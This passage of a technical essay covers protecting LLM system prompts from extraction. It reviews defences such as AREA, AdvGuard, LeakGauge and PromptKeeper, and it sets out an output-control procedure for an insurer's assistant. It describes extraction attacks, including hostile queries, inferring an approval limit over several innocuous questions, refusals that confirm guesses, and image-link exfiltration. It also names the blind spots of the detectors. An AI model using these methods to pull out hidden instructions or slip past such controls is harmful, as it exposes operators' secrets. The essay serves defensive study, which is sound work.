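The comparison may be a little unfair to PromptObfuscation. Following Pape and colleagues' own case study, Yang and colleagues trained it on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions. An operator could instead train it on questions from its customers, which might preserve more of the prompt's behaviour.

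Yang and colleagues also prove that a replacement needs a minimum number of adjustable values. If there are |S| possible prompts with different effects, and each value has L distinguishable levels, it needs at least

log |S| / log L

values. This is a small number in practice. An 800-word prompt has perhaps 1,100 tokens, each carrying at most 17 bits, so with 256 levels about 2,300 values would do. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 for a single token. The soft prompt has plenty of room, and the hard part is finding the right values from a limited set of examples.

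Encoding the prompt also can't hide everything in it. The insurer's assistant still needs the function's name and arguments to write a correct call to `pay_claim`, so it might reveal them when a customer asks. LeakBench doesn't test attacks like output2prompt, which infers a prompt from ordinary answers. A defence that preserved all of the prompt's behaviour would presumably preserve the evidence that output2prompt uses.

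### Attention drift

Most developers who try to protect a prompt just add an instruction not to reveal it. Yang and colleagues looked inside the three models to see why this so often fails.

When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from it. Components called attention heads calculate these weights. Within a head, the position that the model is writing from has a vector q, and each earlier token i has a vector kᵢ. The head scores each token by

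sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is 3 higher gets 20 times.

For each model, the researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 hostile queries and 100 differently worded instructions against disclosure, giving 200,000 cases. They divided the average attention weight on the instruction's tokens by the sum of that average and the average weight on the hostile query's tokens. The resulting share tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, even for the first token of the answer. They call this shift away from the instruction "attention drift".

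They then traced where the difference arises. The model's internal representations of the two pieces of text hardly differ in size, and the vectors kᵢ differ only slightly. A clear gap first appears in the scores, and softmax then widens it. The scores probably differ because the user's latest request is more relevant to what the model is about to write.

Their formula for the final step is useful for judging how much it explains. Most scores are negative and contribute little, so the formula counts only the others. Let ρ be the fraction of a text's tokens with a score of zero or more, and μ the average of those scores. For a hostile query and an instruction of equal length,

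weight on query / weight on instruction ≈ exp(μ_query − μ_instruction) × (ρ_query / ρ_instruction)

In successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, μ was 0.727 for the query and 0.631 for the instruction, and ρ was 3.58% and 3.31% respectively. The ratio of query to instruction is 1.10 × 1.08, or 1.19, compared with 1.64 for Mistral. A 19% advantage for the query doesn't seem enough to make a model ignore an instruction. But the formula uses average scores, so it understates the effect of a few tokens with very high scores. Such tokens probably cause the large gaps that Yang and colleagues report.

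### What a correlation with attention can show

The difference in attention could help predict whether an attack will work, but it doesn't establish that the shift in attention causes the leak. A model has processed the whole input before it writes its first token, so it may attend to the hostile request because it is already likely to comply. Low attention to the instruction also doesn't prove that the instruction has no influence. The main measurements cover only the last layer, and earlier layers mix information between tokens, so the instruction's content could reach the answer through other tokens.

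To show that something inside a model causes leakage, researchers need to change it and see whether leakage changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the model's internal activity just before it answered, separately for attacks that led to leaks and attacks that did not, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the model's activity generally made it reproduce more of the protected text, while subtracting it generally had the opposite effect. Their detector's risk score moved in the same direction as the leakage. This is better evidence that something inside the model drives leakage, but it concerns the model's overall activity and doesn't isolate the role of attention.

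### AREA

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, AREA, is also a partial test of their explanation. It keeps the system prompt and the instruction against disclosure, and adds a soft prompt of only eight vectors after them. Training adjusts these vectors with three aims:

1. When the model begins its answer, it should pay more attention to the instruction than to the user's query.
2. It should answer hostile queries with a fixed refusal that the instruction specifies.
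3. It should answer ordinary queries as it would have done without the defence.

| Model | Leakage with the instruction alone | Leakage with AREA | Usefulness with the instruction alone | Usefulness with AREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.73 | 1.57 | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | 1.40 | 7.64 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.76 | 2.06 | 6.64 | 6.27 |

AREA leaks slightly more than the vector methods, but it keeps most of the usefulness because the model can still read the original prompt. It also gave the best balance between leakage and usefulness on four other models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Training took about nine minutes per prompt, compared with 12 to 39 for the vector methods.

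Removing the attention aim made AREA less effective, which supports the explanation. Removing the refusal aim weakened AREA slightly more, so much of the benefit may come simply from training the model to refuse.

The researchers also tried AREA on three working agents: one that plays a character, one with many complicated rules and one that retrieves documents. With AREA, all three performed about as well as they did without a defence. With PromptObfuscation, only the character agent did. The insurer's assistant, with its rules and tools, is more like the other two.

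Repeated attacks can still get information past AREA. In one test, GPT-4.1 kept rewriting hostile queries based on the model's answers. When the researchers used the real prompt to pick out the most revealing answers, their similarity in meaning to the prompt rose to about 0.67 after 450 queries. Most of these answers were paraphrases or general restatements. A real attacker would receive the same answers without knowing which was closest to the prompt, but wouldn't need the closest one just to learn whether the insurer has an approval limit.

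AREA changes what the model writes, so it is not an output control and could work alongside one. Its standard form puts vectors directly into the model's input, but customers of most commercial models can only send text. For the three agents, the researchers converted the vectors into text instead. Training the vectors still requires access to the model's internal attention weights, so AREA mainly suits companies that run their own model.

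### Linking queries across a session

A control that reads only users' queries needs no access to the model. But existing filters of this kind mostly look for prompt injection, and a user can ask to see the prompt without trying to override any instructions. DataSentinel, a leading injection detector, caught only 38.3% of LeakBench's hostile queries.

Tushar Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard, the system in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, to look for extraction, including attempts that someone spreads over many queries. It works in three stages:

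1. A small language model estimates how likely each query is to be an extraction attempt. AdvGuard blocks the query if the estimate is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and looks for groups with unusually high totals.
3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups. A chain, where each query resembles the last, can have the same total as a star, where all of them resemble one early query. If the network judges the pattern hostile, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

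The researchers mixed four families of attack into five collections of harmless queries. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the hostile queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard caught about 35% of the queries from LeakAgent, an AI system that learns to extract prompts, and LLM Guard caught about 72%. Two adaptive attackers recovered the complete prompt in between 74% and 98% of attempts without AdvGuard, and in at most 9% when it was placed between them and the model.

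AdvGuard's second and third stages start only when a group has 30 linked queries. Until then, it relies on the first stage, which alone caught 69% of hostile queries in long conversations, though at least 95% in a separate test on other data. Many real leaks need far fewer than 30 queries. Someone who wanted the insurer's approval limit could find it by asking about seven invented claims, none of which would look like an attempt to extract a prompt.

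AdvGuard also can't detect whether an answer disclosed anything. It treats a hostile query the same way whether the model would have refused it or recited the whole prompt, and it has no basis for stopping an ordinary query that happens to produce a leak. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) found such leaks when it tested nine model configurations with protected values in their context and only an instruction to protect them. The models disclosed a value in 56 of 219 hostile tests and, without being asked for it, in 5 of 220 ordinary ones. One open-weight configuration produced all five unprompted leaks and 47 of the 56 leaks in hostile tests, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

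### How many flags are right

Hostile queries are probably rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, most of AdvGuard's flags could be wrong. Suppose 100 of an application's 100,000 queries are hostile and AdvGuard catches them all. It would also wrongly flag 3.4% of the other 99,900, or about 3,400, so only about 3% of its flags would be right.

In general, if p is the share of queries that are hostile, R the share of those that the control catches and F its false-alarm rate, then

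share of flags that are right = pR / [pR + (1 − p)F]

With p at 0.1% and R at 100%, the result depends almost entirely on F:

| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags in 100,000 queries | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | about 3,400 | 3% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% |

AdvGuard's results alone cover this whole range. With all four attack families mixed together, it wrongly flagged 0.10% of harmless queries from one collection of conversations and 3.40% from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An operator therefore can't tell from published figures which row of the table applies to its customers.

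Tests with many hostile queries make a control look more precise than it would be in use. Nayan and colleagues describe their mix as one hostile query to nine harmless ones. At that ratio, about 76% of the flags in the WildChat test would be correct, which matches the overall score they report. But some scores in their main results are too high for that ratio. The score for a collection of mathematics questions is possible only if nearly half of the queries were hostile. The 3.4% false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the mix, so the calculation above still holds.

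False alarms also matter more when they accumulate. If they occurred independently, a customer who sent ten messages would have a 29% chance of at least one. They probably cluster on certain customers, such as someone who keeps asking for small changes to the same letter, and AdvGuard's third stage could end that person's session.

### Newer models, retrieved documents and real customers

LeakBench's main comparison uses models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the four models in AdvGuard's leakage tests is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before assistants had system prompts. Newer models may be better at following instructions against disclosure, and may also be better at paraphrasing what they disclose.

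Zhang and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence with LeakGauge, which detects leaks using the probability of a sentence announcing one. They tested it on models including Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. They also tested it on attempts to extract retrieved documents, using 950 cases with five passages each. It distinguished these attempts from harmless queries about as well as it distinguished attacks on system prompts.

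On Llama-3.1-8B, LeakGauge caught 96.3% of attacks on system prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5% and added about 10 milliseconds per query. PromptGuard 2 caught 33.3% at the same rate, or 85.4% after extra training. But if 100 of 100,000 queries were hostile, only about 2% of LeakGauge's flags would be correct at that false-alarm rate.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues covered many more models, including proprietary ones, but tested no controls, tools or retrieved documents. None of these studies measures how well a control protects tool definitions, safety labels or error text. None reports results from live traffic either, where the operator would have to find out which flagged answers really disclosed something.

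The harmless queries in these tests may also be too easy to recognise as harmless. LeakBench's queries fit the task in the prompt, LeakGauge's queries for system prompts are general-knowledge questions, and AdvGuard's include school mathematics and film reviews. None of the test sets focuses on questions about the assistant itself, but the insurer's customers will ask what it can do, whether it can pay a claim and why it won't give legal advice. These questions are much more like extraction attempts than a mathematics problem is, so a control could do well on all these benchmarks and still block answer A, in which the assistant says what it is for.

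## How an output control should decide, step by step

An operator can avoid blocking answer A by deciding what needs protection before choosing a detector. In the eight-step procedure below, the operator carries out steps 1 and 2 before launch, steps 3 to 7 check each answer, and step 8 determines what the recipient gets.

### The published standards

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard comes closest to a checklist for output controls. It has 191 requirements at three levels, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The requirements and levels given here come from a working draft of the chapter on outputs, *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, in a partly translated Japanese edition, so they may differ from the final version 1.0.

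An older OWASP standard for LLM applications includes some checks that the draft chapter lacks. They are in its chapter *V5. Secure LLM Integration*.

NIST's SI-15 is a more general control, under which organisations compare a program's output with the content they expect. *Gateway & Protection / Output Guardrail*, a security reference, applies it to the checks around an LLM's answers. NIST has a project to adapt its control catalogue to AI, and has so far produced a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline for predictive AI (January 2026). As of the project page's last update on October 20, 2026, LLM assistants were still a proposed use case with no draft.

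None of these documents sets out the whole procedure, so parts of it are inferences from the research on leaks and detectors.

| Step | Supported by published guidance | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List and label what the application holds | Labelling data as confidential | Labels for each audience, and a note of what users lose if the operator withholds an item |
| 2. Remove what the model doesn't need | The whole step | |
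| 3. Match credentials | Searching by pattern | Searching for the operator's own keys |
| 4. Allow only expected fields | The whole step | |
| 5. Compare free text with protected passages | Blocking verbatim prompt text, and comparing meaning | Ignoring the parts of the prompt that are public |
| 6. Judge unsafe content | Classifying harmful content | Keeping its policy and thresholds separate |
| 7. Keep count across a session | Rate limits, and monitoring for suspicious series of queries | Counting what the answers reveal together |
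| 8. Choose the response | Redacting, rejecting and asking a person | Matching the response to the item and the recipient |

### Steps 1 and 2: label everything, then remove what the model can do without

The list should cover the whole hidden context and every place an answer can go. AppSec Labs, a security-testing company, asks its clients to identify everything that consumes the model's output, including logs, notifications and generated documents. It is easy to miss one of these places. For example, OpenServ, which offers an AI service to developers, filters answers for text copied from its private prompt on two of its interfaces but not currently on a third.

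For the travel insurer, the labels might look like this:

| Item | Who may see it | Harm if released | Loss to customers if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role description | Everyone | None | They don't know what they are talking to |
| Ban on legal advice | Everyone | None | They may rely on the assistant for it |
| Approval limit | Claims staff, and engineers who maintain the prompt | Helps someone choose the size of a false claim | Little |
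| Name and arguments of `pay_claim` | Engineers | Little, if the function is well built | None, if the assistant still asks for the details it needs |
| API key | The payment software only | Anyone who has it can use the payment service | None |

The last column is for cases like WhatsApp's, where withholding an instruction could harm users. The closest match in the guidance is a question in OWASP's *1. General controls*, part of an online guide called the AI Exchange, about whether the organisation can provide the required transparency into how its AI works.

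In step 2, the insurer moves the key and the limit out of the prompt, as OWASP advises. Leaving them in is risky even if the model never repeats them word for word, because *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* found that answers can still carry usable statistical signals about hidden context.

Tool results can also put an item back into the context after the operator has removed it. If the claims software returns "approved: under the 2,000-euro limit", the limit is in the context again. The software should return only "approved" or "sent to an examiner".

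### Steps 3 and 4: credentials and structured output

The insurer knows its own keys, so the control can strip spaces and line breaks from each answer and search for them. It can store a hash of each key instead of the key itself, and compare that hash with the hash of every stretch of the answer that is as long as the key. A hash is a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover a long random key.

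An exact search finds only the keys on its list. To catch others, the control must also search for patterns, such as the prefix and length that a service gives all its keys. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, considers pattern matching a basic filter, adequate for rudimentary violations. A pattern search will also flag made-up keys in sample code, but few of an insurer's customers will ever see such keys.

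Many applications also pass structured data, with named fields, to a web page or another program. The draft chapter requires, at Level 1, that all output be checked against a strict schema and rejected if it doesn't match. The older standard adds that the check should confirm required fields and exclude unnecessary ones. Suppose the insurer's web page expects `claim_number`, `status` and `next_step`. If the model adds `fraud_score: 0.83`, the control can reject the output without working out whether a fraud score is sensitive.

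A schema restricts where text can appear but does little to restrict its content. If `next_step` accepts any sentence, the model could put the approval limit in it. The insurer can limit the field to a list of approved values, or send its contents to step 5. The older standard also has the application suppress error messages from the model's interface, since they may contain the prompt.

The control should check links separately because they can disclose information to someone other than the reader. When an answer contains an image link, the customer's browser may request the image automatically, and the address can carry hidden text to an outside server. Under a Level 2 requirement in the draft, applications must prevent this, for instance by loading images only from approved sources.

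### Step 5: free text

The easiest check on wording uses a canary token, a random string that the operator puts in the prompt only for this purpose. If the string turns up in an answer, the model has almost certainly copied it, so the check produces practically no false alarms. But it catches only answers that include the string. It will probably catch an answer that recites the whole prompt, but it will miss Answer B, which paraphrases one rule.

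A model could also write the canary in an encoded form, and the older OWASP standard includes an entropy check for this reason. Entropy measures how varied and evenly spread a text's characters are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. English prose has a little over 4 bits per character, while Base64, a common encoding with 64 symbols, can reach 6. The check has large gaps, though. Hexadecimal has only 16 symbols and can't exceed 4 bits, and a cipher that swaps each letter for another leaves the entropy exactly as it was.

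The same standard includes checks on length and language. An 800-word reply from an assistant that usually writes 80 words deserves a closer look. A language check would have caught the French answers that got past one of the controls in Jiang and colleagues' study. An insurer with French customers, though, would have to compare the answer's language with the question's.

At Level 2, the draft chapter calls for output filters to "detect and block responses that reproduce verbatim segments of system prompt content". Taken literally, this would block answer A if the assistant introduced itself in the words of its role description, but it would let answer B through. The draft doesn't specify a minimum segment length or distinguish public from protected parts of the prompt. The control should therefore compare answers only with passages labelled as protected in step 1. An operator who needs to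 pass an audit against the literal wording could keep the introduction out of the prompt and have the application supply it.

Catching B requires comparing meanings. MITRE's entry on unvalidated output from generative AI, reproduced in Mondoo's *CWE 1426*, recommends "semantic comparators" for text that looks different but means much the same. Embeddings are one option, but a judging model is probably better for the insurer if it is asked a narrow question, such as whether the answer would reveal the size of the approval limit to a reader. The judging model must be given the limit to check this, so the control should accept only a yes or no from it and never show its explanation to a customer.

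### Steps 6 and 7: unsafe content and running totals

A plain refusal is usually acceptable for unsafe content but not for the approval limit, so unsafe content needs its own policy. At Level 1 in the draft chapter, a classifier scans every response for hate, harassment and sexual violence. The insurer can use such a classifier as supplied, without adding the approval limit to its list of harmful subjects.

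Step 7 deals with answers that each reveal little but add up. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, also from the AI Exchange, lists suspicious series of inputs among the things to monitor, and SecureFlag recommends rate limits to slow probing. Neither measure would necessarily stop an outsider who can find the approval limit with seven polite questions. To prevent that, the control would have to track what its answers have already ruled out.

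Suppose the insurer wants to prevent customers from narrowing the 100 possible limits to fewer than 20, whatever they ask. Before looking at the true outcome, the control should work out how many limits each of the two replies would leave, and answer only if both numbers are at least 20. In the seven-question exchange, it would refuse to answer the third question, since either reply would leave at most 13. A customer who began by asking about 1,900 euros would get no prediction, because "not approved" would leave only 18.

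If the control checked the true outcome first and withheld only replies that would reveal too much, a withheld reply would mean "not approved". Deciding in advance avoids this, but it turns away an honest customer with an ordinary claim. Giving everyone the same reply to questions about automatic approval would be simpler and only slightly less helpful.

### Step 8: redact, refuse, ask or rewrite

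One FINOS security control requires organisations to redact, encode or reject output that breaks policy. Encoding keeps a browser from running an answer as code but doesn't hide anything from a reader, which leaves redaction and rejection. The draft OWASP chapter and PromptKeeper add two more options.

| Response | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Redact part of the answer | A key or function name in an otherwise useful answer | The gap can show that something was there |
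| Refuse | Unsafe content, or a subject the operator openly declines to discuss | It can confirm a guess |
| Ask a person | Rare cases with serious consequences | Delay and staff time |
| Write a new answer from a substitute prompt | Free text that gives away a protected instruction | The new answer may be much less useful |

The draft reserves human approval, or making the user log in again, for high-risk content at Level 3. Staff could not review everything a detector flags. If each review took two minutes, AdvGuard's highest false-alarm rate would have them spend 113 hours on harmless cases alone for every 100,000 messages.

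Streaming limits the choice, because an application that shows text as the model writes it can't withdraw what the customer has already read. FINOS describes cancelling the answer as soon as a check finds a problem, which still exposes the text briefly. To catch keys, the control can hold back as much text as the longest key and release it only after checking it. To compare meaning, it must hold back at least a sentence. An insurer whose answers are short may as well check the whole answer before showing it.

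The control also needs a log. OWASP's AI Exchange recommends recording the output and any filtering or blocking, but if the log contains a leaked key, an attacker could steal the key from there. Under the draft chapter, operators log each redaction of personal data without the redacted value. The same rule makes sense for credentials such as keys.

### Refusals that confirm a guess

If the control blocks the assistant from stating an approval limit only when the figure is correct, the block confirms the figure. With 100 possible limits, an outsider needs at most 99 attempts to find the right one. The email-drafting assistant revealed its word limit this way at every control setting Jiang and colleagues tried.

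They trace the mistake to a habit from content safety, where a refusal is enough because the aim is to keep unsuitable text from appearing. To keep a secret, the service has to behave as if the original answer had never leaked it.

The risk that a refusal confirms a guess depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Refusing on an exact match with a random 128-bit key is safe because nobody will guess the whole key, but refusing on a match with its first three characters could let someone work out the key piece by piece. A pattern search avoids the problem because it treats false keys and real ones alike. OpenServ replaces copied prompt text with a short refusal. In principle, this could confirm a guessed passage, but a long passage is hard to guess word for word.

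Instead of refusing, PromptKeeper answers using a substitute prompt. Jiang and colleagues create this prompt by asking the same model to draft instructions for a general chatbot, then paraphrasing the draft by hand until it is about as long as the real prompt. With the substitute in place, the email-drafting assistant repeated every guess at its word limit, whether or not the guess was right. PromptKeeper can also switch prompts partway through a streamed answer, so the text continues without a visible break.

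This protection makes answers less useful overall when the detector flags too many of them. In the LeakBench scores for Llama-3.1-8B, PromptKeeper averaged 5.57 points for usefulness. If an ordinary answer is worth 7.64 points and a generic one 3, that average would mean PromptKeeper replaced roughly 45% of the ordinary answers.

The real prompt without its protected passages would be a better substitute for the insurer than a general chatbot prompt. It would keep the role description, the tone and the published claims procedure, so the new answer would still be somewhat useful. If this shorter prompt worked well for every question, the insurer should make it the main prompt, which would complete step 2.

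Even this substitute can fail when a customer guesses at the limit, because a model that doesn't know the limit may agree to any figure, and an insurer can't have its assistant promising to approve claims of 5,000 euros. A fixed reply is safer for questions about the limit, as long as the question triggers it regardless of whether the answer would be true. The insurer can test this by running the same questions on two copies of the assistant, one with a limit of 1,500 euros and one with 2,000. If the replies differ consistently in any way, including how long they take, the control is leaking the limit.

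### The five answers, for a customer and an engineer

Suppose the insurer has not yet cleaned up its prompt, so all five answers are still possible. One recipient is a customer on the website, and the other is the company's engineer, who maintains the prompt and has logged in to an internal test version.

| Answer | Decision for the customer | Decision for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A: the role | Pass. The role description is public, so shared wording doesn't matter. | Pass, for the same reason. |
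| B: the approval limit | Replace with "We approve some claims automatically, and our staff review the rest." The meaning check catches B, and customers may not see the limit. | Pass. The engineer may see the limit and has to check that the rule works. |
| C: `pay_claim` and its arguments | Rewrite as "I can pay an approved claim. I need your policy number, the amount and your bank account." Customers need the details but not the function's name. | Pass. The engineer needs the exact name and arguments to find faults. |
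| D: the API key | Remove the key, keep the explanation of the failed payment and alert the security staff, who replace the key. Only the payment software may have it. | The same. The engineer doesn't need the key to test the assistant, and the answer would leave a copy of it in the chat history. |
| E: a 1,900-euro claim would be approved | Replace with "We decide once you have submitted the claim", the reply to every such question. Repeated predictions would reveal the limit. | Pass. The engineer may see the limit, so its consequences reveal nothing new. |

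The fixed reply for E avoids "I can't predict that", which would be untrue of an assistant that has the rule in its prompt.

The control applies the engineer's column only to users who are logged in as engineers. It treats everyone in the public chat as a customer, including people who say they work for the insurer and engineers who actually do. The draft OWASP chapter requires safety filters that vary with a user's role only at Level 3, so an operator aiming for Level 2 may have only one set of rules. In that case, the operator should use the customer's column for everyone and let engineers read the prompt where they edit it.

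### Setting the thresholds

Steps 5 and 7 produce estimates, and the operator has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let p be the probability that an answer leaks a protected item, M the cost of missing the leak and F the cost of a false alarm. Passing the answer costs p · M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) · F. Flagging is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs the insurer 5 euros, because some of the customers affected will telephone. With invented costs for the leaks, the thresholds are:

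| Item | Cost of a missed leak | Flag if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 50,000 euros | 0.01% |
| Approval limit | 200 euros | 2.4% |
| Function name | 1 euro | 83% |

An answer with a 10% chance of leaking is worth flagging if it could reveal a key or the limit, but not if the worst it could reveal is the name `pay_claim`. A single threshold for the whole prompt would be badly wrong for at least one of these items.

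The same costs can be used to decide whether a stricter setting is worthwhile. In the invented PromptKeeper example, reducing the share of missed leaks from 5% to 1% raised false alarms from 6% to 19%. If 100 answers in 100,000 leak, the stricter setting stops four more leaks but causes about 13,000 more false alarms, at a cost of roughly 16,000 euros for each extra leak stopped. That cost is reasonable for protecting the key but far too high for protecting the limit.

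A detector's score is not a probability. To estimate the probability of a leak from a score, the insurer would have to have staff check how many answers in a sample with similar scores really leaked something, and repeat this when the prompt or the model changes.

The cost of a missed leak should include only the harm the leak adds, so 200 euros may be too high if a fraudster could soon find the limit another way.

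### What the procedure leaves to judgment

Whether to protect the approval limit is a business decision. The fraud team may want it kept secret, while the customer-service team would like to tell people what to expect. If the insurer has staff check a random sample of small claims, it may decide that the limit can be public, in which case B and E should both pass.

The labels can also protect something the insurer shouldn't be hiding. If the prompt includes an instruction not to mention the insurance ombudsman, and someone labels that instruction confidential, the control will block answers that reveal it. Someone other than the prompt's author should therefore approve the labels, preferably someone who deals with complaints.

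Substitute answers raise a smaller question of honesty, because the customer doesn't know that the control replaced a more specific answer. A notice would be fairer, but it would recreate the side channel, since it would appear only after a leak. The insurer could instead state on its website that the assistant doesn't disclose some of its internal rules, which would at least tell customers that they may need to ask a person.

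Some customers can already infer part of what the insurer wants to hide. Suppose someone has waited three weeks for a decision on a 2,100-euro claim and asks why it is taking so long. The true answer is that the claim went to an examiner, which implies that the limit is below 2,100 euros. The insurer should probably let that answer through, although a strict control would replace it. The customer already knows that the insurer didn't approve the claim at once, so the answer adds almost nothing about the limit, and withholding it would leave a customer with a real claim without an explanation. If the claim were hypothetical, the same answer would be a leak.
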